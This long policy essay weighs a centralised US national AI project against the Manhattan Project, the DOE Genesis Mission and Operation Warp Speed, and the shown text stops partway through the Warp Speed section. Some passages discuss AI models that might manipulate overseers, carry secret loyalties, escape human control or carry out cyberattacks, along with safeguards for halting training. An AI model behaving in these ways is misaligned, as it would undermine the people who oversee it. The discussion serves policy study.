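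Secrecy also slowed the search for a method. The Army and the Navy shared little about their uranium work, like helpers on Polanyi's jigsaw who cannot see each other's pieces. Oppenheimer realized only in the spring of 1944 that the Navy's thermal diffusion could feed the Army's plants. Groves then had a thermal diffusion plant running within months. It probably brought the Hiroshima bomb forward by only about a week, but Groves later wrote that he would have built it earlier and bigger had he understood its value.

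Secrecy seems to have kept the project hidden from Germany and Japan, but it failed against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on gaseous diffusion in New York before moving to Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass also spied at Los Alamos, and George Koval at Oak Ridge. Dividing up the knowledge did little to stop spies whose jobs gave them access to it, and the leaks were worst at Los Alamos, where people talked most freely. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

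Even with the bomb's design, the Soviet Union needed years to find uranium and build reactors. A spy who copied an AI model's weights would have the finished product and need only the computers to run it. Merging the labs would leave fewer places to guard, but a single theft could then take all of the country's frontier AI work.

### What the Department of Energy builds

The Department of Energy wants the Genesis Mission to double the productivity of American research within ten years. The mission's central platform gives researchers a single point of access to the department's supercomputers, datasets, AI models and laboratory instruments. The executive order called for a list of at least 20 scientific challenges within 60 days and a first working demonstration within 270 days. It also directed agencies to avoid duplicating each other's work.

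The department published 26 challenges in February 2026, including delivering fusion power faster, making nuclear clean-up cheaper, and digitising eight decades of nuclear records. The list had grown to 33 by July, when NASA, the Department of Defense and other agencies joined, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

The department contributes most in data and specialised models. Its laboratories hold decades of results from particle accelerators, simulations and nuclear facilities, which their staff are converting into a form that AI systems can learn from. The laboratories also train what the order calls domain-specific foundation models, which learn from data in one field, such as materials science, and make predictions in that field. They write some of the software too. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven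 Research* (2026) describes a free package of guidance for AI coding tools, written by a team led from two national laboratories.

The Department of Energy depends on outside money even for its supercomputers, which Groves would have bought outright. Under an October 2025 deal for two new machines at Oak Ridge, the department provides the site, the chip maker AMD and its partners provide hardware and capital, and the two sides share the computing time. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago is adding two more with Nvidia and Oracle.

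The Department of Energy showed the platform at a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026, about a month before the deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that some of the audience were disappointed to see a recorded video. It showed users logging in once, choosing a commercial frontier model through a "Model Access Gateway" and combining it with the laboratories' data and simulation tools. A recording is weak evidence that outsiders could already do useful work on the platform. Better evidence came in the autumn, when the department reported that more than 450 people had attended a hackathon and begun to connect their own research to the platform.

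### What it gets from companies

On 18 December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia among them, but not Meta. The agreements are memorandums of understanding, and the signatories had either answered a request for information or were already working with the national laboratories. Such memorandums are easy to agree on quickly because they usually commit nobody to spend anything.

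The Genesis Mission Consortium, which the department launched in February 2026, gave the companies a more definite role. RTI International, a non-profit research institute, runs it for the department, and it has working groups on AI models, data standards, computing and robotics. Members contribute computing power, model access or expertise in return for access to the department's data, scientists and facilities. In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced that members had committed more than $800 million. The consortium then had 41 members from industry, non-profits and philanthropy, in addition to the national laboratories and nuclear weapons sites.

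By November the roughly 70 members had committed $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The commitments cover computing credits, model access and tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for use of their models, so little of the total is money the department can spend. Google's $40 million, for instance, consists of AI tokens and cloud credits, according to the American Institute of Physics. If companies value these gifts at list price, the cost to them is presumably lower. The credits are also good marketing, because a scientist who builds a year's work around one company's model may later pay to use it.

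Public spending is easier to track. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts $320 million in awards to develop the platform. The Department of Energy set aside about $293 million more for teams working on the challenges. Under its terms, small teams could apply for $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and larger ones for $6 million to $15 million over three years. The largest award, $60 million for nuclear energy, was well above that range. The department had chosen 297 projects by October, according to its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The $320 million and $293 million together would cover less than five days of the compute spending OpenAI planned for 2026.

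Other agencies have promised more than $5 billion, including over $1.3 billion from the Department of Defense in the 2027 fiscal year. It is hard to tell how much of the money is new. IFP notes that most of the Department of Energy's share comes out of its regular budget, including money for work its Office of Science was already funding. According to Clare Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. Both accounts could be true if the department has put the Genesis name on AI research it would have paid for anyway.

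### Does it train a frontier model?

The Genesis Mission has not announced any plan to train a frontier general-purpose model. The executive order calls for models in particular scientific fields. The Department of Energy's fact sheet *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes the mission's AI agents as built on "the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry". The department adapts some of those models to its own work after their developers have done the expensive training.

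Genesis-Science-1 comes closest. It is an open-weight model for scientific computing, which the department announced in July 2026 with a small American company, Arcee AI. The national laboratories choose research tasks, supply data and judge the results. Arcee is responsible for finding the compute and for all the training, from pre-training onwards (Arcee AI, 2026). Researchers will be able to download the weights, so neither partner will control who uses the model. Arcee's largest earlier model is substantial, with 400 billion parameters, but the company has far less compute than the leading labs. If the project succeeds, the United States will have a public scientific model alongside the private ones, similar to Switzerland's Apertus but trained by a company.

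By late 2026, the Department of Energy's home page for the Genesis Mission referred to harnessing "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the executive order had used "AI", but the new term covers the same databases, scientific models and commercial subscriptions.

### Owner or customer

Zhang Zhipeng (2025), in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, an opinion piece for the *South China Morning Post*, argues that the Genesis Mission reverses the wartime relationship between the state and innovation. He writes that the state owned the means of innovation in the 1940s, but is now an ordinary customer for technology it doesn't own, control or even understand.

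The order's six uses of "subject to available appropriations" are weak evidence for his claim that nobody has funded the mission. An American president can't appropriate money by executive order, so such language is routine. Congress's behaviour is stronger evidence. Groves never had to argue for his budget in public, but when the White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office, both chambers rejected the request. FedScoop reports that a Senate draft in November offered at most about $468 million for Genesis work.

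Zhang is right about general-purpose models. The department uses them on terms that the suppliers largely set, and it accounts for a small part of their business. DuPont could not have sold Hanford's plutonium to anyone else, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell the same models to millions of customers. The wartime government also controlled the patents, but Genesis teams usually keep what they invent and the government gets a right to use it, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026).

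The state is more than the customer he describes. It owns scientific data and instruments that the companies want, so much of the arrangement is closer to barter. The wartime government also relied on private firms for knowledge it lacked, as the extra fuel at Hanford shows, but ownership of the result has changed since then. A company can now use what it learns from the laboratories' data and experts in its next commercial model, and IFP warns against partnerships that simply hand public data and expertise to industry.

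Being a customer also has an advantage, because scientists can switch models through the gateway if one company fails or withdraws. Switching would be harder if the department had put everything into a model of its own. Having several suppliers protects less against errors that their models share, and the studies of correlated mistakes suggest there are many of these.

### What the department should leave to others

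IFP argues that the department should build only where private companies are unlikely to do the work. Its case is strongest for datasets. Brookhaven National Laboratory started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank, and Google DeepMind later used it to train AlphaFold, the protein-structure model that won its makers a Nobel Prize. No company had much reason to spend decades collecting the data, and without it AlphaFold would have had little to learn from.

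IFP is more cautious about new models, because industry already leads there. It thinks a public model is worth the money if it will be open, if building it trains scientists, or if it draws on knowledge that only the laboratories have. Genesis-Science-1 could meet all of these conditions, though Arcee's staff do the training and may learn more from it than the government's scientists. For automated laboratories, IFP recommends that the department avoid fields where start-ups are already well funded and look for neglected ones, such as research on microbes that live without oxygen.

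IFP comes closest to recommending coordination without building in its advice on computing. Because companies spend so much more than the department on AI data centres, IFP suggests the department might do better to coordinate others and reduce their risks than to lead alone. This is sensible for the largest training runs, but it doesn't justify giving up public supercomputers altogether, since the laboratories need them for classified work and for simulations that have few commercial buyers. A government without its own computers would also find it harder to check what the companies tell it.

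IFP's other complaint is that the Genesis Mission lacked focus, with 26 goals to the Manhattan Project's one. The comparison is a little unfair, since no single test could show that the output of science had doubled. But 297 projects, most of them small, will make it hard to tell whether the programme worked. Nearly all of the first-year figures count money, members and projects, and none measures scientific productivity. IFP expected resistance to a shorter list, because members of Congress want money for the laboratories in their own states. The department has since lengthened the list and funded projects in all 50 states, and in late November Gil was still on his way to ask Congress for more money.

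## Proposals for a single national AI project

The Genesis Mission leaves frontier training to companies. A few researchers, and a commission that advises Congress, have proposed that the US government take charge of it. Their plans are mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they differ considerably on what the state would own, who else would take part, and who could stop the work.

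### From defence contracts to a merged lab

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known proposal in 2024. In *The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading Western labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

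Aschenbrenner presents a national project mainly as a forecast. He thinks that once officials believe superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) is close, they will not leave it to a start-up. He imagines the labs, the cloud companies and the government forming a joint venture that would deal with the Department of Defense much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. He doesn't expect the military to employ the researchers directly. The state would still be the builder, because it would decide what to train and would control the result. No such project existed in early December 2026, but the period his forecast covers has more than a year left.

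In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan advisory body, made a similar idea the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, according to MeriTalk. The commission wanted multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority rating for their orders, so that suppliers would serve the programme first. It stressed public-private partnerships but gave no investment strategy, as Reuters reporter Anna Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. The recommendation did not require the labs to merge, and the government could have carried it out by giving large contracts to several competing labs. The commission made no recommendation on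 AI safety.

The commission's attention seems to have moved elsewhere since then, although two of its members, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the AGI plan in an interview for Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). That November the commission urged Congress to start a large initiative on quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). Its working paper *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the old definition of AGI but is mainly about open models and the data China gathers from its factories. *Two Loops* warns that even successful limits on training compute may not stop China from gaining an advantage this way.

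The commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November, with 30 recommendations. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the main ones. On AI, the commission wants independent security checks on Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, and it wants exporters to prove that selling advanced chips to China won't use up capacity that American buyers need. The summary doesn't mention an AGI project, but it doesn't cover all 30 recommendations, so the omission is only weak evidence that the commission has dropped the idea. Schriver and Kuiken are now the commission's chair and vice chair.

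### A project that its own staff could stop

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes seven safeguards in case the US government centralises AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should. She tries to prevent a problem that arose with the atomic bomb, when scientists with doubts had no reliable way to reach the president.

Under her plan, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately. A duty officer would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a civilian board of technical experts would make the final decision. These approvals would limit the damage a saboteur could do by claiming to be worried about safety. Staff could also file a formal objection anonymously through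 a representative, and a panel would have to resolve it.

The board would vote before and after pre-training, before the project's own staff use the model, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the next step is acceptably safe. Approval would require a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025, and she concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

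That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the usual reason for a national project, which is to be first. She accepts that fear of a foreign rival could lead the project to tolerate some risk of catastrophe. The board she proposes would have authority from Congress, but its members would still need the courage to refuse a president who thought China was about to win.

One clear advantage of a single project is that it could set one list of conditions for stopping development, and no domestic competitor would gain by ignoring the list. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts this with Anthropic's safety policy, which at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was getting ahead.

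Officials also need time to find out that something is wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the White House, which cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. But officials can receive a warning quickly and still not understand what is happening. In Robot Insurgency, a 2025 exercise run by the American research institute RAND, participants played senior US officials during a wave of cyberattacks and had to discuss a response without knowing whether a foreign state, terrorists or the AI systems themselves were responsible. Similarly, OpenAI took four days in July 2026 to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own agents. A single chain of command shortens the time between a decision and a halt, but officials can still need days to learn enough to make that decision.

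### Two ways to share a single project

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Forethought suggests limiting a single project's power by confining it to pre-training and safety testing. The project would have to share models close to its best with the companies that adapt and sell them. This arrangement would also remove duplicate pre-training runs.

Much of the improvement in reasoning models came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pre-training. Under the plan, a company with enough chips could therefore take the public model and make it much more capable than the tested version. The project would then have to police later training too, or accept that frontier development would continue outside it. All the companies' products would also inherit the shared model's flaws.

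Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes sharing the ownership instead. The United States, its allies and the big technology companies would pay jointly for the data centres and do their frontier training there. They would begin with a pilot, increase the investment if it worked, and later fold in the remaining projects. One model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries paid different amounts for different levels of access. (It also became notorious for running late and over budget.)

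Belfield ranks his plan against a private project and a purely national one, with 1 as the best of the three.

| Property | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids adversarial racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are his judgements, not measurements. He does not add them up, but if all seven properties counted equally, the private and national projects would tie at 16 points and the allied project would do much better at 10 (lower is better). The allied project's poor rank on feasibility matters more than its total suggests, because its other advantages don't matter if it never starts.

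Belfield argues that allies would make the project safer because they could withdraw from it. They have leverage because the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. But he expects Washington to make the final decisions after consulting its partners. He also doubts that the East Asian allies could easily break away, because they rely on the United States for defence. The threat of withdrawal might therefore be weakest from the countries whose chips the project needs most.

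### How large a national project could get

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated for Epoch AI what a US national project could train by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would pool the private sector's chips and spend 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year in 2025 terms, which matches NASA's share at the peak of the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, equal to $122 billion a year.

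| Step | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The Apollo share of GDP, for each of three years | $244 billion a year |
| Chips | 80% of the money buys hardware, and a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year | About 1.7 × 10²² operations per second |
| Training run | 100 days at 40% of the chips' top speed, using a number format that doubles that speed | 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations |
| Check against chip sales | Nvidia's US sales grow on trend, and one project gets most of the chips | The equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, and a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations |
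| Power | All those chips are at one site, and newer chips use less energy | 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average |

Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and two years ahead of the existing trend. They thought the power was available because American utilities already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could move a project to the front of the queue.

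Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, which is three times the Apollo figure, or about 2.4% of the GDP that Berg and Ho used. That total includes ordinary cloud computing and buildings abroad, but if a third of it went to AI computing in the United States, these four companies alone would match the proposed national budget. An Apollo-scale budget is therefore no longer a reason to expect a government to outspend the industry.

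The remaining gain would come from pooling compute. Berg and Ho thought this would give the largest project four to five times as much and advance progress by about a year. Newer figures suggest a slightly smaller gain. OpenAI had about 28% of the five leading labs' compute at the end of 2025, so merging all five would have given it about 3.6 times as much. With training compute growing fourfold each year, that increase equals about 11 months of growth.

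Even this estimate assumes that the merged project could use every chip for training. The labs use many of their chips to serve customers, whose payments help buy new ones. A 100-day run on the whole fleet would also use 27% of a year's computing, while OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 used only about a tenth of its research compute. If a national project limited its largest run to a tenth of its annual computing, that run would shrink to about 7 × 10²⁸ operations. This is still about 3,500 times the compute used to train GPT-4, so the estimate is still a rough guide to what concentration could achieve.

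The date has held up less well, because the calculation assumes three years of spending, from 2025 to 2027, and nobody started. A project that began now could reach the target in time only by taking over chips that companies had already bought. Berg and Ho also point out that very large training runs need smaller trial runs first, and that extra money can't speed these up much. They add that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply just when the US government wanted such a project.

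### What a race does to safety

Pooling would also end the race between American labs. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple mathematical model to show why that might matter. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Teams also differ in enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to win itself, to 1, where it regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

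Suppose that lab A has a capability of 0.8, lab B has 0.6, both know this, and their enmity is 1. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, its score (capability minus safety) would be 0.3. B gets nothing from losing, so it would choose a safety level below 0.3 and win. A can protect its lead only by cutting its safety level to 0.2, so that B can't overtake it even by taking no precautions. A would then win, but with an 80% chance of disaster.

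In general, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the labs' enmity were 0.5, A could choose a safety level of 0.4, and the risk would fall to 60%. A team with no rivals would choose full safety.

The model can also be used to estimate how much a national merger might reduce risk if a foreign rival remained. Suppose that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and that all teams are fully hostile to one another. With six teams, say five American labs and one Chinese, the average lead is one-seventh and the average risk of disaster is 86%. Merging the American labs leaves two teams, which raises the average lead to one-third and lowers the risk to 67%. Most of the risk remains because the merged team still has a rival. The calculation may understate the benefit of merging, since pooled chips should make the merged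 team stronger than a typical single lab. It may also overstate how hostile American companies are to one another.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. In their model, with two hostile teams and the same range of capabilities, the risk is 50% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% if every team knows them all. Polanyi's scientists depend on seeing each other's results, and a government that publishes comparable test scores for every lab could help the labs learn from one another in the same way. If the model is right, the scores could also show each lab how much caution would make it fall behind.

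These percentages aren't forecasts. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, whereas real customers may pay more for a system they trust. The modeled teams also cannot make agreements, face no regulation, and compete in a single race with one winner. For judging a national project, the most serious omission is deliberate misuse. The model counts only accidents, so a lone team that built a safe system and used it to seize power would get a perfect score.

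Forethought adds that competition can also make labs more cautious. Rivals have reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Teams inside a merged project might still race one another for compute and promotion. Forethought's researchers expect a single project to reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much if the alternative is several well-regulated labs.

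### China's response

Forethought finds it unclear whether a single project would intensify or ease the race with China. A larger American lead would reduce the pressure to hurry, because the United States could slow down later without falling behind. Pooling chips might therefore speed up development at first but allow more care at the dangerous stage. But China could respond by centralising too, and might do it more efficiently. It could also try to delay the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had presented the project to voters as a way to beat China would find it harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

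How strongly China would respond to an American project depends partly on its current AI goals. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a debate in Beijing that focuses less on AGI than Washington's does and more on using AI in factories, hospitals and other parts of the economy. If that is still true, an American crash programme to beat China to AGI could help push China into competing for it. Limits on Chinese access to chips would make it hard for China to match the American project's compute, at least for some years, and stealing the project's models would cost much less.

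RAND also published eight scenarios in 2025 for how AGI might change the balance of power between countries. In these scenarios, the degree of centralisation is one of the main factors in who gains. They suggest that the number of projects matters outside the United States too, but they reflect what their writers think is plausible and can't show how China would behave.

### Whether one project is harder to rob

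Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a government project. He believes that China could easily steal the labs' methods and model weights, and that no private company can withstand a determined foreign intelligence service by itself. The government could vet staff, watch them constantly, make them work in secure rooms and guard the data centres.

The weakness he describes was real when he wrote. RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. The third should stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the top two are for attacks by states. Belfield reported in September 2024 that no company met the third level. RAND also found, in work Hastings-Woodhouse cites, that protecting weights from a determined state may be impossible without government help.

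The US government could secure several labs without merging them, either by protecting them itself or by setting a high security standard and making them pay to meet it. Forethought's researchers see no reason in principle why it couldn't, although they say they aren't security experts. This would involve some duplication, since each lab would need its own guards, vetting and specialised hardware.

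A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to spend on each. It would also be a far more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it sooner and harder, before the defences were ready. If it grew larger than all the separate labs combined, it could have more people and buildings to protect. Forethought therefore can't say whether a merger would make theft more or less likely overall. It does think fewer attackers would succeed, because better defences would keep out criminals and weaker states. China might still get in, because it has the skill and would have a stronger motive.

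The value of stealing a model also depends on how far ahead its developer is. Open-weight models have recently lagged the best closed ones by about four to six months, so a thief who took a frontier model in 2026 would have gained roughly that much time. Secrecy would matter far more if the leading project were widening its lead, as Aschenbrenner expects once AI systems do most of the research.

### Who would control it

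Aschenbrenner's strongest argument for state control is that if superintelligence becomes the most powerful weapon in the world, a company's chief executive should not command it. Democracies, he argues, put elected governments in charge of their armies. The courts, laws and habits that restrain those governments have lasted for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI labs, he says, failed at their first test. He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days.

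This is a good argument against private control of a military technology, but a weaker one for a single project, because the old restraints work partly through people who can refuse, such as the generals Aschenbrenner mentions who would not follow an illegal order. An army or civil service made up mostly of AI systems would have far fewer such people, and its obedience would depend on whoever had trained the systems.

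Forethought argues that centralisation is probably a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate power. A merger would remove the other companies that have both the expertise to notice wrongdoing and an interest in exposing it. Someone could more easily build in a secret loyalty, so that the model served one person while appearing to serve the public. The project would have no competitive reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker ones. One project would also probably work more closely with the White House than several could, because there is only one president.

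Rules could reduce these dangers. Congress could require the project to share its models and publish what its systems can do, and could ban it from lobbying or buying media companies. Aschenbrenner suggests Senate confirmation for key officials. Forethought replies that such rules would depend on policy, whereas a company that faces competitors must sell good products to survive. A government could cancel the rules when the project had become powerful enough for them to matter.

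The same researchers say they are uncertain about their conclusion. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems escaping human control below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and say that a higher estimate could change their view. The size of this risk is probably the central disagreement, because people who mainly fear an accident have reason to want fewer developers than people who mainly fear a coup. Forethought also thinks that how well either arrangement is designed matters more than the number of projects.

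### Taking over the people and the companies

A government can move chips and copy model weights more easily than it can take over what researchers know. Some of what they know is what Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people have but cannot fully put into words. In an AI lab, these might include recognising early that a training run is going wrong, or guessing which small experiment will still work at a much larger scale. A merger that drove away experienced people would lose some of this knowledge even if it kept every document.

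Researchers have shown that they can act together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the threat helped bring him back. A national project would impose much more on researchers than a change of chief executive. Aschenbrenner expects it to bring extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Many researchers are also foreign citizens, who normally can't get an American security clearance. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, the leading AI researchers at American institutions were about as likely to have earned their undergraduate degree in China as in the United States.

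Automation could make these losses less serious. If AI systems do most of the research, a project needs models and computers more than staff. Aschenbrenner expects this by the time private labs have superintelligence, and he warns in a footnote that a chief executive who wanted to overthrow the government wouldn't need the employees' cooperation, because machines would already have replaced most of them. The same would be true of an official in charge of a national project. Automation therefore weakens the objection about staff but strengthens the one about power, since employees who can walk out are one of the last checks on their employer. It also wouldn't help much in the first months of a merger, when the project would still depend on people to connect the labs' different systems and judge the quality of the automated work.

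A merged project would also have to choose between the labs' methods. It could fund several internal teams to follow different approaches, as Groves did with uranium, and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each line of safety research. But the same managers would decide when to end each team's funding, and a researcher whose idea they rejected could not take it to a competitor. Forethought expects more bureaucracy and less innovation, and doesn't know whether these would cancel out the benefit of pooled chips. Aschenbrenner's own history gives reason for concern, because it describes how early American officials made the physicist Enrico Fermi wait months for $6,000 to fund his work on chain reactions.

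Buying the companies at their market price would cost trillions of dollars, according to Belfield, and taking them without full payment would lead to lawsuits and fierce opposition in Congress. The Defense Production Act gives government orders priority, but it doesn't give the government the right to run a company. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act might let the president claim so many chips that nobody else could train a frontier model, but she notes that experts dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts. Technology companies also make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and investors value them partly for their AI prospects. If the government took those prospects away, the stock market could crash.

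Belfield concludes that the US government would need the companies to join willingly, and that they would do so only if they could still profit from frontier AI. Many of their employees hold shares and would also want those profits to continue. A merger on those terms would leave the labs' owners with considerable bargaining power over what the project trained and who could buy it. Forethought rejects the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising costs might reduce the number of labs, but a second one can survive as long as the market's revenue is more than twice the cost of training, and a government worried about security can get much of what it wants through contracts.

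## Operation Warp Speed: public money, private developers

In 2020 the US government contracted private companies to supply Covid-19 vaccines, without buying or merging any of them. The programme, Operation Warp Speed, was a partnership between the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services, which announced it on 15 May. Before the pandemic, the fastest new vaccine had taken four years to get from the laboratory to the public, according to *Lessons for the HIV response from structural innovations catalysed by COVID-19*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine on 11 December 2020, less than a year after scientists had sequenced the virus.

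Operation Warp Speed is the strongest precedent for coordination without building, but it wasn't responsible for all of the speed of vaccine development. Public money had supported research on the underlying techniques for decades, and government scientists helped Moderna develop its vaccine. Moderna's first human trial started in March, two months before the programme began. Warp Speed's own contribution is clearer in the number of candidates that reached large trials and the doses that were ready when the trials ended.

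### How the programme worked

Officials began by choosing vaccine candidates. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), a candidate needed good data from animals or early human trials and had to be able to enter a large trial between July and November 2020. Its maker also had to show that it could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

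The programme's leaders also wanted candidates on different platforms, the general techniques for making vaccines. They planned two candidates on each of four platforms, according to an article excerpted in gutsandgrowth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*, but eventually announced six candidates on three platforms. The mRNA vaccines, from Moderna and from Pfizer with its German partner BioNTech, give human cells temporary instructions for making the virus's spike protein, so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Janssen and AstraZeneca put the instructions inside a harmless virus. Novavax and Sanofi (with GSK) made the protein itself, a method with a long record in vaccines such as the one for hepatitis B.

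The government then combined two kinds of funding, which *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines* calls push and pull. Push funding pays for research, factories and trials. Five of the six companies received it, with the first awards made in March and April. Pull funding is a promise to buy the finished product. It matters because an epidemic can fade before a vaccine is ready, leaving its maker without buyers. Between July and October, before the FDA had authorised any vaccine, the Department of Defense ordered 100 million doses from each company. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* puts Warp Speed's purchase orders at $29.2 billion in total.

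A cautious company waits for trial results before it pays for mass production. Under Warp Speed, companies started manufacturing while the trials were running, and the government bore much of the loss if a vaccine failed.

Materials were scarce, and staff at one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that had once arrived within a week. All six candidates had priority ratings under the Defense Production Act, and by December officials had also placed ratings on 18 supply contracts. A rating doesn't create more material, so other buyers have to wait longer. Army engineers also oversaw factory expansions, and the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians.

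Each large trial needed tens of thousands of volunteers. Officials considered running one combined trial with a shared placebo group but preferred separate trials that measured the same outcomes. Companies could therefore start without waiting for one another, and scientists could still compare the results.

The FDA made the final decision on each vaccine. It belongs to the same health department that helped run Warp Speed, so its independence depended on its rules and its staff. It had announced in advance that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. The first two prevented about 95%, in trials that had followed volunteers for about two months after their second dose. Companies overlapped many steps to save time, but GAO found that all of them collected early safety data from small groups before starting their largest trials. They saved most of that time by spending money earlier,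 at the risk of wasting it.

### What happened to the six candidates

The awards in this table come from GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), a second audit. Each paid for the first 100 million doses.

| Company | Platform | First production award | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion, July 2020 | Emergency authorisation on 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion, August 2020 | Emergency authorisation on 18 December 2020 |
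| Janssen | Viral vector | $1 billion, August 2020 | Emergency authorisation on 27 February 2021; a pause that April over rare blood clots; authorisation ended in 2023 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion, October 2020 | No authorisation, despite wide use abroad |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion, July 2020 | Emergency authorisation in July 2022 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion, July 2020 | No authorisation; the EU approved a later version in November 2022 |

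The three companies without an authorised vaccine in the spring of 2021 held $4.6 billion of these awards, slightly more than half. The government could end the contracts early and pay only for work already done, so not all of that money was wasted. By April 2021 it had ordered 1.2 billion doses for about 265 million adults. Officials had deliberately ordered more than they needed because they couldn't know which vaccines would become available.

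Companies met the target in Warp Speed's published plan by delivering more than 300 million doses in the first half of 2021, but early supplies fell well short of what officials had promised. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's chief adviser, had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury calls too optimistic by an order of magnitude. Companies had released 63.7 million by the end of January and 226 million by late March. Getting doses to patients also went badly at first. Health officials told GAO that states often didn't know how many doses they would receive or when, and contracts with drug companies couldn't fix this poor coordination between federal and state governments.

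### Moderna's grant and Pfizer's order

Moderna and Pfizer used similar technology and received authorisation a week apart, but they had different deals with the government. Moderna had never brought a product to market. In April 2020 the health department awarded it $430 million for trials and other development work. In August the Department of Defense ordered 100 million doses at $12.25 each, plus $3 a dose if the FDA authorised the vaccine by the end of January. Moderna received money as it met milestones, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The government also had the option to buy up to 400 million more doses at $16.50 each.

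Pfizer, a large company with many other products, took no American development money. The government promised it $19.50 a dose, payable only after authorisation and delivery. If Pfizer had dropped the vaccine because it was unsafe or ineffective, the government could have ended the contract at no cost. (BioNTech did get development money from the German government.)

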